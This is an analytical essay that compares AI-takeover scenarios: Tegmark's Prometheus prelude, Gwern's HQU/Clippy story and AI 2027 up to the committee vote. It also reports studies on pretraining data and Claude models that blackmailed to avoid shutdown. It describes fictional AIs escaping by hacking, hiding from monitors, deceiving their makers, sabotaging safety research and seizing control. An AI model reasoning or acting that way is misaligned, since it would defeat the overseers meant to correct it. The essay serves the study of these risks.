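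Impett misdescribes the book when he writes that Tegmark "insists" Prometheus would be bound to escape sooner or later. Tegmark says only that Prometheus would probably try to break out and that it is far from certain the Omegas could keep control. He also considers a version in which they release it deliberately because they trust its goals, and he takes seriously the outcome in the prelude, where they keep control to the end.

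### The completed table

The entries are for the prelude alone.

| Kind of event | Event and date | Does the ending follow without it? | Deciders | Time since the previous marked event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | Prometheus redesigns itself, Friday 9 a.m. to Sunday night | No | None, since nobody questions the launch | Unknown; the choice about games came first |
| Awakening | None | – | – | – |
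| Deciding choice | The Omegas give up the games plan, before the launch | Perhaps not: Prometheus might escape and rule in their place | The Omegas, on their security specialist's advice | – |
| Point of no return | For outsiders, between about the third month and the election victories after year two; for the Omegas, none | No, if the whole campaign for influence goes | None outside the Omegas | From about three months to more than two years |
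| Open seizure | None; the Alliance governs openly, but the Omegas stay hidden | – | – | – |

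## Gwern's story: a machine wakes overnight and the world is lost within a month

Tegmark's Omegas keep Prometheus offline because they expect it to try to escape. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, nobody at MoogleBook expects trouble. A reviewer wants better statistics, so a researcher reruns an experiment in which an automated search evolves neural networks and tests them on simulated games. Most such runs fail, and this one is too small to fall under the Taipei Entente, an agreement that makes companies report any run above 50,000 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a day's work for a computer doing a thousand trillion operations a second). The limit is a response to an accident with an AI called FluttershAI, which probably took more than 75,000 petaflop-days. A reportable run would require a month's notice and an ethics board, so the researcher would miss his deadline.

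### Headings from a second to a century

Gwern's nine headings give the rough time since the run began, from "1 Second" through a minute, an hour, a day, a week, a month, a year and a decade to "1 Century". Each period is between four and sixty times as long as the one before, and on this scale the halfway point between a second and a century is about sixteen hours. The machine wakes on the first night, so its awakening comes near the middle of the headings even though they span a hundred years.

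In the first three sections, almost nothing visible happens except that the researcher leaves for the bars. The reader gets used to long explanations of machine learning and to each section covering far more time than the last. Then "1 Week", by far the longest section, describes events day by day from one Friday to the next, so readers spend most of their time on the days when people lose control.

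The steadily growing headings also make the takeover feel smoother than it is. The AI gains power in bursts on the first night, on Sunday and on the following Thursday, with hours or days of work in between.

### The first night

During the first hours the run gets lucky and gains a small advantage, which compounds. Gwern lists several possible causes without choosing between them: a better constant in one line of code, a deeper network, a memory fault that the search happened to fix, a faulty chip that gave the program too many resources, or a design that people abandoned thirty years earlier.

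At 3 a.m. the system, HQU, "groks" a set of tasks. Grokking is when a network that already gets its training examples right suddenly learns the general rule behind them. HQU's new rule includes the concept of an agent that exists within a world, and Gwern writes, "HQU now has an I." This would appear as a small bump on the researcher's graphs, but he isn't watching them.

HQU can now work out that it is in training and that its reward comes from a piece of software, similar to software it has learned to manipulate. HQU then reads an old web page about an AI called Clippy that behaves well until it makes a treacherous turn. Someone has censored the training data with a secret list of sensitive terms that does not include "paperclip". To predict what Clippy will say next, HQU has to model Clippy's motives, and it notices that Clippy's circumstances match its own.

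### How a tiny probability changes the choice

HQU at first assigns a probability of perhaps 0.001 per cent to the idea that it is Clippy. Later the probability reaches 0.1 per cent and is rising by "1 log odds" an hour. The log odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds have risen about a hundredfold, from about 1 to 100,000 to about 1 to 1,000. At a constant rate, that would take about 4.6 hours if the logarithm is natural, or 2 hours if it is base ten. Gwern doesn't specify which he means, but elsewhere in the story he gives log(1000) as about 7, which is the natural logarithm. He gives the rate only for the moment when HQU has reached 0.1 per cent, so it may have been different before then.

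At that rate HQU would need nearly seven more hours to assign a 50 per cent probability to being Clippy, but it doesn't have to wait because the imagined reward is so large. In a simplified version of its reasoning, ordinary behaviour earns a reward *r*, while acting like Clippy earns *R* if HQU is Clippy and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability that HQU is Clippy, acting like Clippy is the better bet when *pR* is greater than *r*. *R* must therefore be more than 100,000 times *r* when *p* is 0.001 per cent, but only more than 1,000 times *r* when *p* is 0.1 per cent. The reward HQU predicts is astronomically larger than that. Pascal's wager has the same form, in that even a small chance of an infinite reward is supposed to justify believing in God.

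HQU grows more confident that it is Clippy by observing itself. The idea makes it slightly more interested in learning to hack, which is what one would expect of Clippy. A careful reasoner would discount this evidence, since the idea would have made HQU interested in hacking whether or not it was true. But perhaps being Clippy just means behaving like Clippy, in which case the belief makes itself true.

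Readers questioned this step in the LessWrong comments on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. One asked how HQU could compare its own reward with that of a fictional AI, and why training would produce a system that plans for the largest reward instead of one that repeats whatever has earned rewards before. Another, mlogan, asked why HQU didn't infer from posts about well-behaved AI that it might be one of those, and try behaving well first, since it could still switch to Clippy's plan later. Algon replied that HQU might hold back if, for example, it suspected that people already had a well-behaved AI, but that it would probably turn against them anyway, and that this was more likely the fewer rival AIs there were. The plot depends on HQU finding the villain's story more rewarding than any other, which Gwern simply stipulates.

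### From the escape to the collapse

MoogleBook gives its systems live internet access so they can practise on real websites, and because nothing very bad has happened so far. HQU finds a badly written site, breaks in and copies itself out. From then on Gwern calls it Clippy.

Clippy now has to choose between speed and stealth. Moving quietly over years or decades would give it a better chance overall, but only if its makers haven't noticed the escape. If they have, lying low would be fatal, because there is only one copy. Clippy assumes its makers kept careful logs, so it chooses speed. Gwern calls this the biggest mistake it will ever make, though an understandable one. Nobody has noticed anything, and the takeover is fast because Clippy overestimates how closely people are watching it.

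If Clippy had chosen stealth, it would probably still have won, but much later, so by the deletion test the choice affects only the story's pace.

Over the weekend Clippy steals cryptocurrency, rents computers, finds a flaw in widely used software and spreads to a billion devices. On Monday it turns people against one another online, especially the researchers who have begun to study the infection.

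Also on Monday, a government AI called LevAIthan notices that something is wrong. To make it as safe as they could, its builders divided it into many sub-models, each below human ability, which communicate in forms people can read. People stand in for some sub-models at random so that the rest cannot pass hidden messages. These precautions make LevAIthan slow, and its warning takes most of the day. In its summary, it finally tells the laboratory's managers to "push the big red button now, you monkeys". The managers have no authority to do so, so they start a second run to check for a false alarm before telling their superiors. Clippy destroys LevAIthan with hijacked drones and makes the attack look like environmental terrorism.

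On Wednesday a few people understand what they are facing. On Thursday network operators carry out old emergency shutdown plans, human networks crash, and Clippy2 finishes training. The shutdown hurts the companies that comply and causes a global recession, but most of Clippy's machines keep running.

### The 90 per cent

On the second Friday of the story, Gwern compares Clippy's computing power with humanity's. HQU ran for a day on 4,096 chips, each worth at least eight ordinary devices, which makes 32,768 device-days. The half a billion devices Clippy captured would provide 3.5 billion device-days in a week, about 107,000 times as much, which Gwern rounds to 100,000. (Clippy captured them only on Sunday, so a fairer count of five days would give about 76,000.) The largest earlier run, LevAIthan, was perhaps a hundred times the size of HQU's, so Clippy has used about 1,000 times as much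 computing as LevAIthan. Gwern concludes that Clippy accounts for about 90 per cent of all the computing ever spent on the largest AI runs, and humanity for the rest.

This doesn't follow from his own rule that if something grows *k*-fold each period, the latest period accounts for (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total. For *k* = 1,000 that is 99.9 per cent, while 90 per cent would be right for *k* = 10. Adding up the runs directly gives almost the same answer. If the largest runs up to LevAIthan had doubled in size each period, they would total about twice LevAIthan (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), and Clippy's share would be 1,000/1,002, or 99.8 per cent.

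The mistake understates Clippy's lead but doesn't affect the plot. Other calculations in the story are right. For example, Gwern writes that if costs fall by 10 per cent with each of 16 doublings, they end at 0.9^16, or about a fifth of where they started.

### Does the machine really wake up?

Just before humanity's end, Gwern interrupts the story to insist that Clippy2 isn't conscious and doesn't really think or plan. He says it only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", but adds in brackets that the deaths are real.

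When a commenter asked whether Gwern meant this or was mocking people who believe humans are special, he confirmed that it was mockery. His serious point was that whether a machine "really" thinks matters to safety only if the missing quality leaves it permanently unable to do something important. He argued that if an AI can run fleets of drones without consciousness, people working on AI safety should stop discussing consciousness.

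The 3 a.m. scene is partly a parody of stories in which a machine comes alive while its inventor is away. The researcher himself wakes with a start that night, worries that he has set up the run wrongly, and goes back to sleep. Gwern describes this as one of the awakenings that people forget every night.

The plot still needs HQU to have a concept of itself. Without one, HQU couldn't recognise that a story about another AI might apply to it, and it would finish its tasks. It doesn't need feelings, resentment or a new aim, since it pursues reward both before and after 3 a.m. The awakening is therefore the same event as the capability jump, and it fits only the half of the definition about a system recognising itself as an agent.

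The text about Clippy may be easier to replace. One commenter thought HQU's reaction to it made little sense, but that Gwern could have used another flawed goal instead. Algon read the scene as HQU learning a plan from Clippy's example rather than discovering its own identity. On that reading, any document describing a profitable takeover would have had the same effect.

### Who could have stopped it

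Of the AIs in these stories, HQU most clearly makes a decision. Before it breaks out, it considers what Clippy would do and what a safe AI would do, whereas Prometheus never hesitates in the prelude. If HQU had behaved safely, the run would have ended with an excellent score. But this might only have delayed a takeover, because MoogleBook's European division has already found that sudden leaps like HQU's can happen in a much wider range of models than people thought.

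The researcher has one chance to change the ending, when he wakes up worried. If he had looked at the graphs, he would have seen only a bump, so he would have had to stop an apparently successful run on a vague feeling. An auditor might have wondered why one training episode was so long and earned no reward, but MoogleBook has no auditor.

The managers at the national laboratory are better candidates. By Monday Clippy is on so many devices that nobody could remove every copy, and Gwern never explains what the red button does. But Clippy2, the model that can beat people at almost everything, doesn't exist yet, and an alarm on Monday might have interrupted its training. Gwern writes that a model of its size would normally take so long to train that people would shut it down first, and Clippy only avoids this by inventing a much faster method. The point of no return therefore falls between Sunday's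 infection and Thursday.

Most of the others are distracted. The MoogleBook researcher spends Monday arguing online about whether America should intervene in Portugal, and his colleagues don't get much done either.

### What readers objected to

One commenter knew most of the research Gwern cites but still couldn't work out how HQU was built. In the story, an evolutionary search seems to run outside another learning process, and he couldn't tell which of the two had the experiences Gwern describes. He also asked why, if people could run the enormous number of trials such a search needs, slightly less advanced systems hadn't already taken over the world. And he wondered whether the plot needed the references. Grokking, for instance, is one of several ways a model might improve suddenly, and nothing later in the plot depends on it.

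A story about a single night needs a good explanation of why no weaker system escaped earlier. Gwern's explanation is luck, along with the treaty that keeps most large runs under supervision. But if sudden leaps are possible in many kinds of model, as the European researchers found, it is harder to see why HQU was the first to escape.

Another commenter called the links a "Gish gallop", a debating trick in which someone makes more claims than an opponent can check. A third gave the example of MuZero, a game-playing system. Gwern had cited it for the claim that a network can learn to search ahead internally, although MuZero's designers built in its search procedure. Others replied that MuZero trains its network to predict the results of that search, so the network might learn to do some of the searching itself. A defender also pointed out that supporting each step of one argument is different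 from piling up unrelated arguments. Much of the thread then became a dispute over what "plausible" means. Gwern later changed the page to hide the links until the reader reaches the end.

A cryptography researcher objected that no cryptocurrency uses the kind of arithmetic the theft depends on. Gwern replied that real cryptocurrencies have failed through even sillier errors. The same critic thought that an AI scattered across rented computers would run at least 100,000 times slower than on its original hardware, partly because signals take so much longer to travel between them. Gwern answered that much of the AI's work consists of separate simulations that need little communication, and that people who had trained small models over the internet had seen a slowdown of about five times. His answer works better for Clippy's searches than for the training of Clippy2, where the machines have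 to keep exchanging updates and the plot depends on a training method the AI invents.

Other readers doubted that control of the internet would give an AI control of the physical world. One pointed out that new machines need factories, and that Clippy risked a panic by acting so openly, which could lead people to shut everything down. Gwern replied that readers kept overlooking the nuclear war and engineered diseases in the story. A commenter, PoignardAzur, accepted that Clippy could kill everyone but doubted it would survive long afterwards, because it would have to run power stations and supply chains with the robots that already existed. Gwern thought computers alone would need far less electricity than a whole civilisation, and that the AI would have plenty of time to solve the problem. If PoignardAzur is right, humanity still loses, but nobody ends up ruling the world.

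### Can reading about bad AI make an AI worse?

Some readers worried that the story could help cause what it describes. One asked Gwern to keep it away from web crawlers. Another, Yitz, suggested flooding the internet with stories about friendly AI for a future system to identify with. Someone replied that HQU follows Clippy because Clippy's plan promises more reward, which a friendly story might not do.

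Researchers have since studied the simpler part of this idea, that a model may behave the way its training text leads it to expect AIs to behave. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that the many online predictions of dangerous AI could become self-fulfilling. It cites an experiment in which training a model on documents about reward hacking (getting a reward without doing the intended task) made the model hack rewards. The paper suggests filtering "AI doom" text out of training data, though this might make models less capable.

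Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. The team trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The team tested each model on thousands of short scenarios, each with one good and one bad option. They had written the artificial documents to match the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks.

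| Training text | Bad option chosen, article scenarios | Bad option chosen, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios that the documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the bad option about as often as the 51 per cent recorded, and the extra bad text made no difference to the textbook scenarios. The fall from 45 to 31 per cent after filtering is better evidence that ordinary discussion of AI makes models somewhat worse.

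The team then trained all the models further to act as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time in the article scenarios, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. The model trained on extra text about bad AIs now also did better than the unfiltered one, perhaps because early exposure had made the bad behaviour easier to train away. Text about bad AIs added later in training could have a more lasting effect. The team took one of the scenarios from *AI 2027*, in which an AI must decide whose goals its successor will have. Tice and colleagues warn that their models are small and that choosing an answer is much simpler than carrying out a plan.

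The AI company Anthropic studied a larger system, Claude, after Claude models had blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that Claude's safety training hadn't covered such situations, so it treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI character to do. They thought it had most likely learned those expectations from science fiction. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

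They then trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This shows that such stories can help, but the team didn't train a model without science fiction to see whether it would blackmail anyone. The Next Web (2026) quoted Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil", a broader category than science fiction.

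These experiments make one part of HQU's story more believable by showing that what a model reads about AI can affect how it acts. None tested the other part, in which the possible reward is so large that a system acts on a very small chance that it is the villain.

### The completed table

| Kind of event | Event and date | Does the ending follow without it? | Deciders | Time since the previous marked event |
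|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | A lucky run and a sudden insight at 3 a.m. on the first night; Clippy2 the following Thursday | No, unless a later run repeats the first; probably not without the second | None | – |
| Awakening | HQU recognises itself as an agent, 3 a.m. | No, unless a later run repeats it | None | None; it is part of the first jump |
| Deciding choice | HQU breaks out while the researcher is asleep | No, unless a later system does the same | HQU | Probably a few hours |
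| Point of no return | Between the infection of a billion devices on Sunday and Clippy2 on Thursday | No, if the whole spread goes | Perhaps the laboratory's managers, on Monday | About 2 to 6 days |
| Open seizure | Human networks crash, Thursday | Yes | None | Up to 4 days |

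## AI 2027 up to the committee vote: many actors, then one choice

HQU escapes within a night, while its researcher is asleep, but in *AI 2027* more than two years pass before an AI secretly works against its makers. Hundreds of researchers and officials are watching for much of that time. Both endings follow from the same events, which run from mid-2025 to October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues cover the first eighteen months in five chapters, then give each month of 2027 its own chapter.

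### The research speed multiplier

Kokotajlo and colleagues use an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to measure how much OpenBrain's AIs speed up its research. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with its AIs as it would in a week and a half without them. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so an AI that writes code thirty times as fast as a person raises it by much less than thirtyfold.

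The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability, which accounts for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from using more computing power, which still grows at its normal speed. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall AI progress about (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5, times as fast, which AI 2027 rounds to about 5.

A high multiplier doesn't mean progress can continue at that speed for long. Suppose human researchers would halve the cost of training a certain model every year for five to ten years and then run out of improvements. With a multiplier of 100, AIs would halve the cost every 3.65 days but run out of improvements after 18 to 37 days.

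| Date | Newest AI doing the research | Multiplier | Average growth per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | – |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 6–7% |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 15% |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 | 36% |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 25 | 58% |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50 | 100% |

The growth rates in the last column follow from the multipliers and rise all the way down the table, but nothing in the table resembles HQU's sudden insight at 3 a.m. If the multiplier changes linearly between these dates, OpenBrain makes a little over eight years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress between January and September 2027, including about three years' worth in the last month.

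AI 2027 comes closest to a capability jump in March 2027, when OpenBrain makes two breakthroughs at once. One is a training loop in which a model uses a lot of computing power to think about a problem, a new model learns to reach the same answer quickly, and the process repeats with the new model. The other is "neuralese", which lets an AI keep its thoughts as long lists of numbers instead of words. Neuralese could carry over a thousand times as much information as a word or word fragment, which carries about 17 bits.

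The result is Agent-3, which can do any coding task better than the best human engineer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. But the multiplier only goes from 3 to 4, because experiments still take time and Agent-3 is still poor at deciding which ones are worth running.

The plot depends on the intelligence explosion as a whole, because OpenBrain would never have Agent-4 without it. No particular moment in the explosion is necessary, since missing any one of these models would only make OpenBrain reach the next one later.

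The smoothness depends partly on the speed the team chose. They mostly extended existing trends up to the end of 2026 and were much less sure about what came after. They thought the progress they describe in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At five times the speed, each month in the table would shrink to about six days, and people inside OpenBrain might well experience the change as a jump.

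### How Agent-4 comes to work against OpenBrain

No scene shows an AI turning against the company. OpenBrain has a document called the Spec, which sets out the goals and rules its AIs should follow, and it trains each model to follow them. Researchers can observe how the model behaves, but they can't check whether it has adopted the goals. In a long note, Kokotajlo and colleagues give their best guess at what goes wrong:

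1. A model first learns to predict text by imitating every kind of author. At this stage it is harmless.
2. OpenBrain trains it to play one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. This works, and the model also learns what it is and what situation it is in.
3. OpenBrain then trains it to succeed at long, difficult tasks. Strict honesty sometimes gets in the way, so the model's idea of honesty loosens until a convenient phrase no longer counts as a lie. It also learns to gather resources and impress people. At first it does these things in order to be helpful, but working through that reason every time is costly, and eventually it pursues them for their own sake.
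4. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more of this training, until little of the assistant is left. Agent-3 helps to grade it but can no longer follow its thoughts.

In AI 2027, Agent-2 is mostly aligned, meaning its goals mostly match the Spec. Agent-3 has the wrong goals but isn't plotting anything. Agent-4 knows that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and is willing to deceive the company to achieve them.

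The second step fits half the definition of an awakening, because the model comes to recognise itself. But OpenBrain causes this deliberately, and the model behaves well afterwards. Self-recognition starts the disaster in Gwern's story, whereas the damage in AI 2027 builds up over months from ordinary training that rewards results.

In episode *50* of his podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked Lifland how likely the scenario's details were. Lifland recalled that the team had given Agent-4's particular kind of goal a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. That is low for something so central to the plot, but many other goals would work just as well, as long as Agent-4 had a reason to hide them.

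AI 2027 sets aside other parts of the older robot plot in two footnotes. According to one, the story doesn't depend on whether the AIs are sentient or truly understand anything, and readers may replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands". Gwern made nearly the same point through mockery.

The other footnote concerns escape. In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it got out, could probably hack into outside servers and survive there. By August, officials worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign power, and they agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres. But Agent-4 stays where it is, because OpenBrain already plans to let it design its successor, and a detected escape would put that at risk.

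AI 2027 doesn't rule out an escape. An AI might leave if it found it hard to control its successor's goals, or if it expected the race with China to make any punishment hasty and ineffective. Copies outside the datacentre could also act without human approval. But the footnote describes escape as the less likely course, so the officials' preparations guard against the wrong scenario.

### Who acts and who decides

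The shared part has far more actors than either of the other stories, but few of them can change the ending.

| Actor | What they do before the vote | Could they have changed the ending? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's leaders | Concentrate on AI research, keep their best models secret, and go on using Agent-4 after the first warnings | Yes, by stopping Agent-4 in September |
| OpenBrain's safety researchers | Collect the evidence and ask for a halt | Only by persuading others |
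| China's leaders | Order the theft of Agent-2 | Perhaps, since the theft keeps the race close |
| Spies | Help with the theft and pass on secrets | No; China has several inside the project |
| The White House | Rejects nationalisation, gets nowhere with a treaty, and creates the committee | Perhaps |
| Trailing American companies | Ask for rules that would slow OpenBrain | No |
| Outside testers | Warn that a smaller model could help amateurs make biological weapons | No; OpenBrain releases it |
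| America's allies | Discover how little they know and call for a pause | No |
| The whistleblower and the press | Make the evidence against Agent-4 public | Yes in the slowdown ending, no in the race ending |
| Congress | Sends subpoenas | No |

Many of the actors who can't change anything have power in other matters. Congress can normally regulate a company, but AI 2027 dismisses Congress and the courts in a footnote as too slow and too poorly informed, and adds that Congress may also be too divided or too deferential to the president. By the time the trailing companies ask for regulation in July 2027, OpenBrain has won the president over. Britain has an agreement to test OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain has defined "deployment" as release to the public, so the agreement doesn't cover models it uses only internally.

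Outside testers examine Agent-3-mini, the cheaper model, a week before its release. One of them trains it further on published data about biological weapons, and the instructions it then gives for making them look alarmingly effective. OpenBrain relies on users being unable to retrain the model or talk it out of its safeguards while it stays on the company's servers. Nobody outside the company and government gets to test Agent-4, the model that matters most.

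One of the clearest choices in the early chapters is whether China's leaders should steal Agent-1 in mid-2026 or wait for a better model. They think they can steal from OpenBrain perhaps only once, because the company will notice and tighten its security. They wait until February 2027, when their spies take Agent-2 in under two hours. The spies use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy about 4 per cent of the model from each.

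If China had stolen Agent-1 instead of Agent-2, it would have had a weaker model and probably no second chance to steal a better one. Lifland told Filan that the theft was why China was still only a few months behind when the committee voted. Without it, OpenBrain's closest rivals would have been the other American companies, whose models in July were approaching the level OpenBrain had reached in January. OpenBrain might therefore have had about six months to spend on safety instead of two. The theft doesn't determine the ending, because OpenBrain's leaders could have raced anyway, but it makes a vote to slow down much harder to win.

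In the same month, a staff memo gives the president options ranging from leaving OpenBrain alone to nationalising it. He follows advisers from the tech industry who warn that nationalisation would destroy what makes the company valuable. The scenario doesn't show what happens if he nationalises it, so a reader can't tell whether government ownership would have led to more caution or to a faster race.

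### The evidence and the vote

OpenBrain catches Agent-4 after Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of it and they do better on some safety research. Noise would normally make a neural network worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been putting some of its ability into doing the work badly on purpose, and that the noise interfered with the sabotage.

Researchers also have probes, detectors trained to recognise bad intentions in a model's internal activity. The probes repeatedly signal that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Finally, the researchers have deliberately trained some models to be hostile and found that OpenBrain's usual methods neither remove the hostility nor reliably detect it.

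None of this proves that Agent-4 is hostile. Probes raise false alarms, and the experiments with deliberately hostile models show only that good behaviour is weak evidence of good intentions. Less worried staff add that Agent-4 could do little harm while other AIs monitor it in a secure datacentre. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but afraid of losing their lead.

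The AI 2027 team thought it very plausible that a real Agent-4 would avoid getting caught. If Agent-4 isn't caught in the story, OpenBrain keeps using it without a vote and the race ending follows, so only the slowdown ending requires the discovery.

In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the New York Times. The public reacts angrily, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress and the company's power, expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full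 speed.

The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. If one member of the majority had switched sides, the vote would have been tied, and two switches would have reversed the result. The scenario doesn't name the members or explain what happens after a tie. It attributes the decision to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are also present before the vote in the race ending. Nothing in the shared story makes one result more likely than the other.

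The committee vote is the clearest deciding choice in the three stories. The committee discusses both options, either could win, and the scenario follows each to a different ending. A worried member would need a second member's agreement to reverse the choice, whereas Tally's director could have ended the danger by herself.

### How open the choice still was

The committee has the power to stop Agent-4, but earlier decisions have made that option expensive and the evidence for it weak.

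The move to neuralese in March probably matters most. Before it, researchers could read a model's written reasoning to get a good idea of what it was thinking. Afterwards they have to rely on probes or ask the model to summarise its own thoughts. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if the AIs still reasoned mostly in honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Nobody at OpenBrain debates the change, so it doesn't count as a deciding choice, but it may be a bigger reason for the committee's uncertainty than any argument made in October.

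OpenBrain has also made it harder for its own staff to object. In January the group with full knowledge of Agent-2 includes 200 of the company's researchers, only ten of whom work on alignment. In May the company sidelines or fires some people who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they might leak information. By September Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily work, including its cybersecurity, so stopping it would disrupt the whole project.

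In August China approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success. A treaty would have been hard to enforce, because each side would need a way to check the other's datacentres, but negotiators would have had a couple of months to work on it. By October, opponents of a slowdown can describe a treaty as a desperate last-minute measure.

However, the argument about China is weaker than it sounds. In August DeepCent's AIs give it a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain had in June. If the gap stays at two months, DeepCent will have a multiplier of about 25 in October, the same as OpenBrain had in August using Agent-3. On these figures, going back to Agent-3 would make the race roughly even, though OpenBrain would lose some further time designing a safer system.

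The government could also have given OpenBrain more computing power. In August the White House drew up a plan to transfer other American companies' datacentres to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The transfer would have raised OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, while DeepCent had 10. The opponents of a slowdown mention sabotage and a treaty as ways to protect the American lead, but not this plan. The president uses it only after the committee has voted to slow down.

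Lifland's account of the writing suggests that he and his co-authors saw little room for a good ending by October in the story. They tried for a while to write a slowdown that would still end well if two or three months weren't enough to solve the technical problem, but couldn't make the international politics realistic.

### How the forecast has held up

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. For each prediction, they calculated how fast reality had moved as a percentage of the scenario's pace. The average across categories was about 65 per cent. They averaged by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions, wouldn't dominate the result. Averaging the predictions individually gave 75 per cent.

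AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the progress it describes in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Its authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would move that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

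In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. AI progress may not have sped up by the same amount, because they also dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had lagged badly. In both cases the forecasters were assessing their own predictions, although they published the individual predictions for 2025 in a spreadsheet that others can check.

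The multiplier is hard to compare with reality. In the scenario, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The best evidence so far concerns coding, which is only part of that research. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. In an April 2026 survey, however, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast. They may well overestimate how much their company's products help them, and Kokotajlo's own estimate was 2.

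He used that estimate to predict when AI would fully automate coding. He assumed that if AI makes coding *u* times as fast, then *u* − 1, the improvement over working without AI, doubles every five months. He also guessed that coding would be fully automated when *u* reached about 20. For *u* to rise from 2 to 20, *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting in August 2026, that gives May 2028, more than a year later than in the scenario. If Anthropic's employees were right and *u* was already 4, the same calculation would give about the end of September 2027.

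The team's forecasts became later during 2025 and have since become earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project titled its 10 November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Even an accurate forecast of speed would be little evidence about the vote. The updates now estimate when AI would reach each level if everyone developed it as fast as technically possible, so they deliberately leave out any decision to slow down. They do offer some evidence about the situation a real committee would face. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but in early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real leader was at most two months ahead. A committee at one company would then have several competitors as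 close behind as DeepCent is in the scenario, and its vote would have much less effect on the outcome.

The rivalry with China has developed differently too. In the scenario, the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI research in mid-2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* counted this as a probable miss, since its authors expected to have heard about it by August. They still thought the scenario was about right in putting China's best models some six months behind the American ones. If China stayed that far behind and never stole a leading model, a committee investigating an AI like Agent-4 would face less time pressure from China.

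### The completed table

The table covers events up to and including the vote.

| Kind of event | Event and date | Does the ending follow without it? | Deciders | Time since the previous marked event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | No single one; the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to about 50 in September 2027 | No, if the whole rise goes | None; OpenBrain's leaders never consider another strategy | – |
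| Awakening | No single one; misalignment builds up during the training of Agent-3 and Agent-4 in 2027 | No, if all the misalignment goes | None | None; it happens during the rise in ability |
| Deciding choice | A whistleblower leaks the memo, October 2027 | Race ending: yes. Slowdown ending: probably not | The whistleblower | About a month after Agent-4 appears |
| Deciding choice | The committee votes 6–4, October 2027 | No, in either ending, if two of the majority change sides | The committee | Less than a month |
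| Point of no return | Not before the vote | – | – | – |
| Open seizure | None before the vote | – | – | – |

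## AI 2027 after the vote: control is lost long before the attack

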